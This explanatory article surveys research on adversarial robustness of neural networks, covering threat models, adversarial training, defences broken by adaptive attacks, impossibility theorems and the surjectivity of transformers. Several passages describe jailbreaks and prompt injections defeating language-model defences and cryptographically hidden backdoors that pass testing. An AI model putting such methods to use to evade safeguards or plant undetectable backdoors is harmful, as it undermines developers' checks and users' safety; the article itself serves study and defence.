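# Can neural networks be made fully robust to a whole class of adversarial attacks?

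## What it means to be fully robust to a class of attacks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training fits to data. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the encoded words of a prompt, and returns a label, a sentence, a move in a game or some other output. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered to make the network give a wrong or unwanted output. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the practice to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by altering the text of emails. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that image-recognition networks fail in the same way, often after changes too small for a person to see.

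Engineers can usually patch a network against an attack they have already seen. Protecting it against every attack in a class, including those nobody has thought of yet, is much harder. Whether this is possible depends a lot on what "protecting" means.

### A worked example

The weakness is easiest to see in a linear classifier, a much simpler relative of the neural network. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total (the score) is above zero and "no" otherwise. Suppose an attacker may change each input number by at most ε, and wants to turn a "yes" into a "no". The best plan is to lower every number whose weight is positive and raise every number whose weight is negative, each by the full ε. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

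$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on the i-th number. With 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the shift is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 5. An input with a comfortable score of 4 drops to −1 and gets the wrong answer, although no single number in it has moved by more than 0.05. Random changes of the same size do almost nothing, because they mostly cancel: the typical shift is about 0.16.

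Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier with enough inputs is vulnerable to changes that look negligible, because the shift in its output grows with the number of inputs even when the change to each one stays fixed. They tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.25.

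The fast gradient sign method applies the same trick to deep networks, using the gradient to tell which direction to nudge each pixel to increase the network's error. It works well, but the reason is less clear. A deep network is not linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crosses many of the regions within which a network behaves linearly. So the linear argument is probably not the full explanation for deep networks, though it does show that linear behavior is enough to produce adversarial examples.

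### Attack classes and threat models

An attack class is the full set of inputs or strategies that an attacker is allowed to use. It is part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. Four examples show how different the classes can be.

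- The attacker may change every pixel of an image, but none by more than ε. This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the threat model allows under a stated distance. Here the distance is the biggest change to any one pixel value (written ℓ∞); other common choices are the number of pixels changed (ℓ0) and ordinary straight-line distance (ℓ2).
- The attacker may replace one small patch of an image with anything at all, and must leave the rest alone. A printed sticker on a road sign is an attack of this sort.
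- The attacker may send any text to a language model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate two versions. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get what the model's developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and diverts it from the user's task.
- The attacker is the opponent in a game and may play any legal moves, a case that Carlini (2018), in *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, includes among the settings where networks need protection. There is no original input to alter, and the attack unfolds over many turns.

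Even the smallest-looking of these classes contains too many images to check one by one. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8, each number can take up to 17 values, so the class around a single picture can hold about 10^3,780 images.

Most research has concerned bounded pixel changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match get past automated filters by cropping the picture or refilming a television screen, and the viewers don't mind. Carlini and several co-authors accept in their 2019 guide that the bounded class is a poor match for real threats. They argue that it is still useful because it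 is precise enough to study, and that a network which fails even there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. That seems right, but success on bounded changes is little evidence that a network will withstand stickers or cropping.

Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box threat model the attacker has the network's full description, while in a black-box one the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention taken from cryptography. Figures from different threat models are not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes this point about patches that spoil a robot's task and triggers planted during training, since the success rate of one attack can't be used to infer that of the other.

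### The min-max formula

Once a threat model has fixed the attack class, one can write down what a robust network would have to achieve. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it this way:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \operatorname*{average}_{(x,\,y)} \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $f_{\theta}$ for the network with those numbers, x for an input drawn from the data, y for its correct answer, δ for a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes. The loss, ℓ, is a number that is large when the network's answer is bad. In the inner problem (the "max"), the attacker finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest for a given network and input. In the outer problem (the "min"), the trainer adjusts the network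 to make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. Adversarial training is the practical version, in which the trainer repeatedly attacks the current network and trains it to answer the resulting examples correctly.

The set $\mathcal{S}$ should include only perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged, because otherwise robustness can be trivially impossible. Mądry and colleagues point out that if each pixel may move by more than half its range, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could do well.

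If the inner maximum were small for every input, no allowed change could fool the network. For large networks, the exact maximum is usually intractable to compute, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random allowed change, takes many small steps that each raise the loss, and pulls the result back inside the budget after every step. When they restarted the search 100,000 times on the same image, the final losses were very close together. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better.

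Their results were a real advance in 2017. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network's clean accuracy (the share of unattacked inputs it got right) was 98.8%. Its robust accuracy, the share it still got right under the strongest attack tried within the budget, was 89.3%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, because a better attack within the same budget can lower it.

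### Four readings of "fully robust"

People use "fully robust" for at least four claims, which run roughly from strongest to weakest.

1. No successful attack exists anywhere in the class.
2. No successful attack exists for nearly all realistic inputs.
3. Nobody can find a successful attack at feasible cost.
4. None of the attacks that anyone has tried succeeds.

Only a proof can establish that no attack exists, and such a proof for a given input is called certified robustness. The claim about nearly all realistic inputs is closer to what the min-max formula measures, because the formula averages over the data. The difference matters if the attacker can choose the starting input, because a network that is safe on 99.9% of images is still vulnerable on one in a thousand, and the attacker will look for those.

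Cryptography judges security by whether an attack would take a feasible amount of computation, and researchers disagree about how to apply that standard to neural networks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts computational effort as part of an attacker's capability, alongside knowledge and constraints, partly because real attacks take resources. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner are wary of artificial limits on that effort, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues use roughly the same standard as cryptography, under which a defence has not made attack infeasible if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

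Most experiments support the claim that no attempted attack succeeds, which can be much weaker than the other claims. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a network's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the worst loss possible within the budget and the loss the attack finds. One defence they examined, which cleans up images before classifying them, scored 75% under the original style of test but 0% under their stronger attack.

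A network can even pass every practical test while having an adversarial example close to every input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a dishonest supplier who takes a perfectly robust network, supposing one exists, and adds a component that flips the answer whenever the input carries a valid digital signature, hidden in tiny changes to its values. Anyone with the secret key can sign any input, so every input has an adversarial example close by. For a tester who lacks the key and can only query the network, finding even one input on which it differs from the original is computationally infeasible. The altered network therefore meets a definition of robustness that requires only that no attack tried succeeds, but not one that requires that no adversarial example exists.

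The backdoored network also meets the standard that no adversarial examples can be found with feasible effort, if the attacker has only query access and no key. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden when the tester can read the whole network, though only for some simple kinds of network. It is less clear whether those networks meet the standard. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one of those constructions, an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder.

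Their own result shows more clearly the difference between saying that no adversarial examples exist and saying that none can be found. They study deep networks with a random first layer and some further restrictions, and they use a slightly different kind of adversarial example, a pair of distinct inputs that produce almost the same output. Such pairs exist in these networks, and an exhaustive search would find them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient algorithm can find them without a secret that the trainer may hold.

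### Why old attacks make poor tests

Early researchers often mistook a defence's success against the attacks they had tried for robustness to a wider class. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on fast-gradient-sign examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Three years later Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on this one-step attack had no robustness to attacks that take several steps.

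Defensive distillation, which trains a second network to match the probabilities that a first one assigns, fared worse. This training makes the second network's output much smoother. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. They attributed this to smaller gradients, reduced in some cases by a factor of 10^30. But small gradients only make adversarial inputs harder to find; they don't remove them. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had designed three new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. Other researchers tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly, and Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily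 Detected*, broke ten such schemes from seven papers.

In the best-known episode, in 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences newly accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed white-box security without a proof. Seven of the defences depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, and their designers had made weaker claims about them.

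The successful attacks were all adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed them against the particular defence after its designers had fixed every detail. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's network produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Testing a new defence on old attacks therefore lets the defender move last, whereas in deployment the attacker does. Athalye and colleagues also stress that the defender has to show that no attack can work, because a single working attack refutes a claim of robustness.

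Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs that a defence's gradients are useless to an attacker, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one. Some later researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that the gradients were sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defences pass the checklist even though their apparent strength comes from bad gradients.

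Defences for language models later failed in the same way. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that a study which tests only a fixed perturbation on a fixed defence cannot support any claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

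Researchers disagree about whether anything stronger than adaptive testing is available. Some think vulnerable inputs near ordinary data are unavoidable because of how distances behave in high-dimensional spaces. Others argue that many networks are surjective, meaning that every possible output is produced by some input. For almost any output an attacker wants, some input will therefore force it, though that input may be far from ordinary data. Researchers who work on certified robustness, by contrast, hold that a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks if the class is defined precisely enough. Still others would build protection into the system around the network, so that an attacker who fools the network gains little.

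## The case that vulnerable inputs near ordinary data are unavoidable

An image made of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label. An attacker fools the classifier by moving a point across a border. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018) that under certain conditions almost every point of a class lies very close to a border, whatever shape the regions have. If real images met those conditions, no amount of training could protect a network against small changes.

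### The isoperimetric argument

The proof is simplest for data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions.

1. Pick a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. There is always one, since two labels can't both cover more than half.
2. The points with any other label then cover at least half of the sphere. Call them the danger region.
3. Expand the danger region by adding every point within a distance ε of it. An isoperimetric inequality is a theorem about how little a region of a given size can grow. On the sphere, no region that covers at least half grows less than an exact half sphere does.
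4. In high dimensions, even a half sphere grows to cover almost everything.
5. A point is safe only if it lies outside the expanded region, and hardly any points do.

Step 4 is the surprising one. The squares of a point's d coordinates sum to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√d in size. With 3,000 dimensions that is 0.018, so nearly the whole sphere lies within a few hundredths of the half sphere's edge. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

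Now draw a random point from the chosen class. The probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer somewhere within distance ε is at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

where V is the highest density of the class, compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. A class that fills the sphere evenly has V = 1, and one packed evenly into a hundredth of it has V = 100.

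For d = 3,000 (about the size of a CIFAR-10 image), ε = 0.05 and V = 1, the exponential is about 0.024 and the constant √(π/8) is 0.627, so their product is about 0.015. At least 98.5% of the points are therefore misclassified or vulnerable to a shift of one twentieth of the sphere's radius. The constant is conservative. For an exact half sphere, a direct calculation shows that only about 0.3% of points are out of reach.

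Pixel values have a fixed range, so images lie in a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound there. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues corrected an error in the bound's exponent in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). The corrected bound implies that if a class fills the cube evenly, at least 99.3% of its points are either misclassified or within a straight-line distance of 1 of a point that gets a different answer. For an image of 3,072 numbers, a distance of 1 is a typical change of about 5 per number on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

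The cube result is much weaker for bounded changes to each pixel, the most studied attack class. With the common budget of 8 out of 255, the general formula gives a negative lower bound on the probability, which guarantees nothing. A better proof wouldn't help much, because some regions grow almost as slowly as the formula allows.

### Which classifiers and which data

The theorem covers every classifier that gives each point a single label, whether or not it is a neural network and regardless of its size or training. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can avoid this result, but an attacker can still do damage by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" region. The theorem proves that adversarial examples exist, not that anyone can find them. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a general theory around that distinction.

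Shafahi and colleagues count any change of label as an attack, even if the new label is correct. For a perfect classifier, the theorem therefore implies that the classes almost touch, so that a tiny change can turn a member of one class into a member of another, which isn't true of photographs of dogs and cats. Other proofs avoid this problem by starting from the region where the classifier is wrong. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain, if that region isn't negligible and the data are spread out enough, most correctly classified points lie close to it. Those proofs don't apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes.

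All these proofs need the data to be spread out. In the sphere bound, V measures how concentrated the data is. With 3,000 dimensions and ε = 0.05, the guarantee disappears once V exceeds about 68, which happens for any class that occupies less than 1/68 of the sphere. Real photographs almost certainly occupy a far smaller fraction of their space, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whereas a random point in the cube looks like television static.

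### Localized data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the question around and asked what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. They proved that at least one class has to be localized, meaning that nearly all of it sits in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. (They call such data "concentrated". The term "localized" comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who wanted to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.)

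A safe point must lie at least ε inside its region's border, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. In 3,000 dimensions, removing a layer of thickness 0.05 from a ball of radius 1 leaves 0.95^3,000 of its volume, or about 10^−67.

Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the regions lie at least 2ε apart except for a small overlap. A robust classifier then exists, which gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region. Their proof doesn't provide a practical way to find those regions from training data, so a robust classifier might exist but be very hard to learn.

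They also give an example on the sphere. One class occupies a cap of radius 0.1 and its density grows without limit towards the centre, so V is infinite for that class and the isoperimetric bound guarantees nothing. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the two classes robustly. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 could flip about a tenth of the first class and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second.

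This doesn't contradict the original theorem. Shafahi and colleagues had already called the question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how distance is measured. The disagreement is about which kind of data natural images are.

### The effect of resolution

Many researchers think that images with more pixels are easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues studied this by enlarging the handwritten digits of MNIST, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that enlarging the images doesn't alter the change per pixel that suffices to fool every possible classifier. Ordinary networks did become much easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attributed to weak training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have almost the same number of dimensions. The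 CIFAR-10 network was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They explained this by the greater variety of CIFAR-10 pictures, which makes each class less tightly packed.

Enlarged digits contain no new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square. The three datasets were pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to trace to one of ten image generators. For each dataset and resolution, they trained four kinds of network in four versions each (one undefended, one adversarially trained, and two that cleaned up the input in different ways), for a total of 192 networks.

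They first checked for localization by fitting a box around each class, using small versions of the pictures. At 32 pixels square, the average figure for the seed classes corresponds to a box with about 10^−1,067 of the cube's volume, and the share shrinks further as resolution rises. The cube bound guarantees nothing about a class this small unless the attacker can change pixels by about half their full range. The attacks that worked typically changed them by 1% or less. The volume estimate relies on artificially varied copies of a few hundred photographs per class, but the margin is so wide that this probably doesn't matter.

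The isoperimetric theorem therefore gives no guarantee about these pictures, but the networks still became easier to fool as the resolution rose. For the most robust network at each resolution, the researchers measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this fell about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for generated pictures. The typical change to a pixel fell by a factor of between 2 and 5. Forcing one particular wrong label took, on average, only two to four times the squared change needed to produce any wrong label.

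Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks' design is responsible. The networks are probably at least part of the cause. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to a network for 64 × 64 images. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so the combination would be about as hard to fool as the small network. It would also have the small network's clean accuracy, which was typically lower. A high-resolution network that is easier to fool than this combination is more fragile than it has to be for the same data. Shafahi and colleagues use the same trick in their proof about enlarged digits.

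### Networks with random weights

Some researchers have looked for the cause in the networks themselves, without assuming that the data are spread out. They study untrained networks, whose weights are random, because these are easier to analyse.

Daniely (2025) shows in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that a convolutional network with random weights very probably gives the opposite answer somewhere near a given input. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Rotating the input is statistically the same as redrawing the first layer's weights, so the network should answer "yes" to a good share of the rotated versions of an input and "no" to a good share of the others. By isoperimetry, two sets of rotations this large are never far apart in high dimensions, so a small rotation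 is enough to change the answer. The proof doesn't give a method for finding that rotation.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single step along the gradient flips a convolutional network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step is about 1/√d of the input's length, which is close to the shortest possible. Here d is the number of values in the input, so 1/√d is 1.8% for an input with 3,072 values, although the proof leaves a constant factor unspecified.

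The reasoning is similar to the worked example of the linear classifier. The network's output is usually around 1 in size, whatever the input dimension d. Its gradient has at least a certain size and hardly changes over short distances, so a step of fixed length is enough to push the output past zero. The input's length grows with √d, so in high dimensions that step is tiny compared with the input.

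These results provide little evidence about trained networks, because an untrained network has not learned correct answers that an attack could change, and training changes the weights. Daniely cites proofs that some trained networks also have adversarial examples, but those networks have only two layers. Both proofs for convolutional networks also need many numbers at each position of the input to give a useful guarantee, while a colour photograph has three per pixel. Adversarial training clearly helps, as Mądry and colleagues showed on MNIST. The most plausible reading is that networks start out fragile and training has to make them robust.

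### The law of robustness

Even where a robust classifier exists, a network may have to be very large to represent it. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If the constant is small, a small perturbation can't move the output far.

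Suppose that a network with p parameters learns from n examples of d numbers each, and fits them more closely than the noise in their labels would justify. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the amount of noise, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A network needs only about n parameters to fit n examples, but with that many parameters its Lipschitz constant is at least about √d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Lowering the constant to around 1 takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

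The proof works by counting functions. Because of concentration of measure, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of a space with a large number of dimensions d. A given function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has only about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching n random labels. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For there to be a reasonable chance that at least one of them matches the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

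Unlike the isoperimetric theorem, this result concerns the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough, by placing a smooth bump on each training example. Having that many parameters doesn't guarantee that a network is robust. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, cites work on one kind of model that stays non-robust however large it gets.

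Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion they call "highly speculative". MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times the size of the robust networks of the time. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that good robust models for ImageNet might not have existed yet because networks were too small.

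The law also requires assumptions about how the data are distributed, though weaker ones than the isoperimetric theorem requires. It allows mixtures of several well-behaved clusters and some kinds of data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface. Without such assumptions, the bound is much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves that for any data within a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order n^(1/d). With MNIST's figures that is 1.01, which is almost no restriction.

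Peter studied an intermediate case, in which extreme values are more common than the original law allows. The original bound still holds if the network doesn't have many more parameters than training examples. For larger networks, the bound weakens, and the number of parameters that a smooth fit provably needs drops from about nd to about n√d. For some data of this kind, no stronger bound is possible.

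The original law covers networks that predict numbers, but *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement of about nd parameters for classifiers. One way around the law is to stop training before the network starts to fit the noise, which Bubeck and Sellke note had already helped in earlier experiments.

A bigger gap is that the law concerns how smoothly a network fits its training data, whereas users care about robust accuracy on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with proofs and no experiments. The paper examines how steep a function must be if it fits noisy training data too closely and therefore does worse on new data. When all functions up to a given steepness are considered, the lower bound on steepness remains of order n^(1/d) even with attacks.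 When only functions with a small loss under attack are considered, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget. Neither result involves the number of parameters, so this theory leaves open whether larger networks are more robust on new images.

### Human vision as a counterexample

People are the most familiar evidence that a robust classifier for photographs can exist. The isoperimetric theorem applies to any classifier, including a person naming what is in a picture. Pal and colleagues describe human accuracy under small attacks as very good, though imperfect. If they are right, their theorem implies that natural images are localized to some degree, and geometry doesn't rule out a network that does as well as people.

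The evidence that human vision is robust is weaker than it looks, though. Nobody has carried out a white-box attack on a person, because an attacker cannot compute the gradient of a brain as they can for a network. Human vision has faced only weaker attacks, and defensive distillation also looked strong when that was true of it. The comparison between people and networks is also partly circular, because the correct label of a photograph is usually whatever people say it shows. If a small change altered everyone's judgement, researchers might conclude that the picture now showed something else.

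The isoperimetric theorem implies that nearly all inputs of some class are vulnerable, and people seem to be a good counterexample to that. But because people are imperfectly robust, they don't refute the weaker claim that every classifier has some vulnerable inputs near ordinary data.

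## The case that some input can force any output

The isoperimetric theorem concerns inputs close to ordinary data. If an attacker can send any input, the question becomes whether the network is surjective, meaning that every possible output can be produced by some input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that many of the networks behind chatbots, image generators and robots are surjective no matter how developers train them.

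This property is separate from robustness to small changes. A classifier could withstand every small change to every ordinary photograph and still have, for each label, some very strange input that produces it.

### Almost always surjective

Jiang and Haghtalab call an architecture "almost always surjective" if, for every setting of the weights outside a set of measure zero, the network reaches every output outside a set of measure zero. The definition allows exceptions among the weights because surjectivity can't hold for every setting. If all the weights are zero, for example, every input gives the same output. Proving surjectivity for only some settings would be uninformative, because training might never arrive at them.

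A set of measure zero takes up no volume, as a line takes up no area in a plane, so a random draw from a smooth distribution has no chance of landing in one. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that training involves enough randomness for the final weights to count as such a draw.

### The fixed-point proof

Their main result doesn't need that argument, because it holds for all weights. It concerns a kind of step that makes up most modern transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models:

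$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$$

Here x is a list of d numbers and f is the computation the step has learned. LN is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the numbers to a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. The "+ x" is a residual connection, which passes the input along unchanged.

Suppose that h is a continuous function of a single number x, that its values always stay between -3 and 3, and that an attacker wants h(x) + x to equal 100. At x = 97 the sum is at most 100, and at x = 103 it is at least 100. Since the sum is continuous, it must equal 100 somewhere between 97 and 103, whatever else is true of h.

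The same reasoning works for lists of numbers if Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the last step. By that theorem, every continuous function from a solid ball into itself maps at least one point to itself.

1. Normalization keeps LN(x) within a ball of fixed size. Since f is continuous, the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
2. Pick any target output y. The attacker needs an x for which f(LN(x)) + x = y, or in other words x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x).
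3. F(x) is never longer than the length of y plus M, so F maps a ball slightly larger than that into itself.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, some x in the ball satisfies F(x) = x. That x produces y.

(Layer normalization is undefined when all the numbers in x are equal, but real implementations add a tiny constant that removes this problem.)

The proof assumes only that f is continuous. Safety training and later updates change f but keep it continuous, so the updated network is still surjective, although the attacker may need a different input to get the same output. The input that produces y differs from y by at most M, just as the solution above was within 3 of 100. In effect, the attacker feeds in the desired output with a bounded correction, and the residual connection carries it through.

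Not every component has this property on its own:

| Component | Almost always surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network with a standard activation (ReLU or GeLU) | No | For a sizeable set of weights, one of the output numbers can't fall below a fixed value |
| Attention, which combines information from different positions in a sequence | No | For a sizeable set of weights, a small first output prevents a very large second one |
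| Either of these inside a step of the form f(LN(x)) + x | Yes, for all weights | The fixed-point proof |
| Retention, a simpler form of attention | Yes | Its output grows without limit and changes sign with its input |
| A step that normalizes last, LN(f(x) + x) | No | Normalization restricts the size of the output |

A "no" in the table means only that the component isn't surjective for a non-negligible set of weights. It may still be surjective for other weights. Jiang and Haghtalab also showed that some simple networks that normalize last can almost always produce every output that normalization permits.

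### Transformers, image generators and robots

A chain of surjective functions is surjective, because one can work backwards from any final output one step at a time. A GPT-style transformer alternates attention and two-layer networks, each inside a surjective step of the form above. Therefore, for any sequence of output vectors, there is some sequence of input vectors that the whole stack maps to it.

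A language model turns its output vectors into text by scoring every token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among them. Surjectivity allows an attacker to push the output vector so far in the direction of a particular token's vector that the token becomes the model's top choice. This works for any token whose vector points in a sufficiently distinctive direction. It is a stronger result than every token having a probability above zero, which is already true of ordinary language models.

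Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They chose 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of 2 to 50 random words. For each token of a target, they used gradient descent to look for an input vector that would produce it, keeping the earlier vectors fixed. The search succeeded for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token. They conclude that getting a model to output a sentence isn't by itself good evidence that the model memorized it, which matters in copyright disputes.

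The demonstration is less alarming than it might sound. The researchers supplied one specially made vector for each token they wanted back, so the information in the sentence came from them. They point out that even the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, is surjective. An attacker who already has a dangerous text gains little by making a chatbot repeat it.

Diffusion models generate images by repeatedly adjusting random noise. If the adjustments add no more randomness, each one has the form "input plus a function of the normalized input", so every image can be produced from some starting point. An attacker would have to control that starting point, which may not resemble the noise the model normally uses.

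The result seems most worrying for robots, because an attacker can know exactly which movement would do harm but be unable to carry it out. Jiang and Haghtalab studied a transformer that controls a walking humanoid robot by reading its observations and previous actions in turn. They proved that for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations forces the model to produce it. The proof constructs the observations one at a time, each forcing the next action. But it assumes that an observation can be any list of numbers. Real sensors have limited ranges and record a physical scene, so the required observations might be impossible to stage.

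### Inputs that users can send

A person who types a prompt can't choose arbitrary vectors. The model looks up a fixed vector, or embedding, for each token, and GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab say their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts.

They also proved that surjectivity fails when a transformer generates outputs in sequence, feeding its first output vector back in as the next input. The residual connection passes that vector through and the other components add only a bounded amount, so the second output always lies within a fixed distance of the first. Even an attacker with full control of the original vectors can't obtain two outputs that are further apart. This doesn't guarantee safety, since the unreachable outputs might all be harmless.

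Counting shows that real prompts can't force every text. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and always picks its top-scoring token. There are about 50,000^m prompts of m tokens, and each gives one response. There are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, times as many texts of m + 10 tokens, so these prompts can force at most about one in 10^47 of those texts.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extended this to attackers who do control the input vectors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model can only tell a limited number of inputs apart. If each vector has d numbers, all embeddings lie within a distance r of zero and the smallest difference that registers is s, then m input vectors can produce at most

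$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{s}\right)^{dm}$$

different texts. The longest text that an attacker can reliably force therefore grows only in proportion to m. Beyond that length, the reachable share shrinks exponentially.

They tested this on models with between 160 million and 3 billion parameters, using gradient descent to find one to five input vectors that would make a model generate a chosen text. The success rate stayed high until the text reached a critical length, then fell sharply. For the model they report in most detail, the critical length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The theoretical maximum length was about 8 to 20 times the length they could force, or 5 to 11 times after refinements. Under a stronger assumption about precision, the number of reachable texts is finite even if prompts can be any length.

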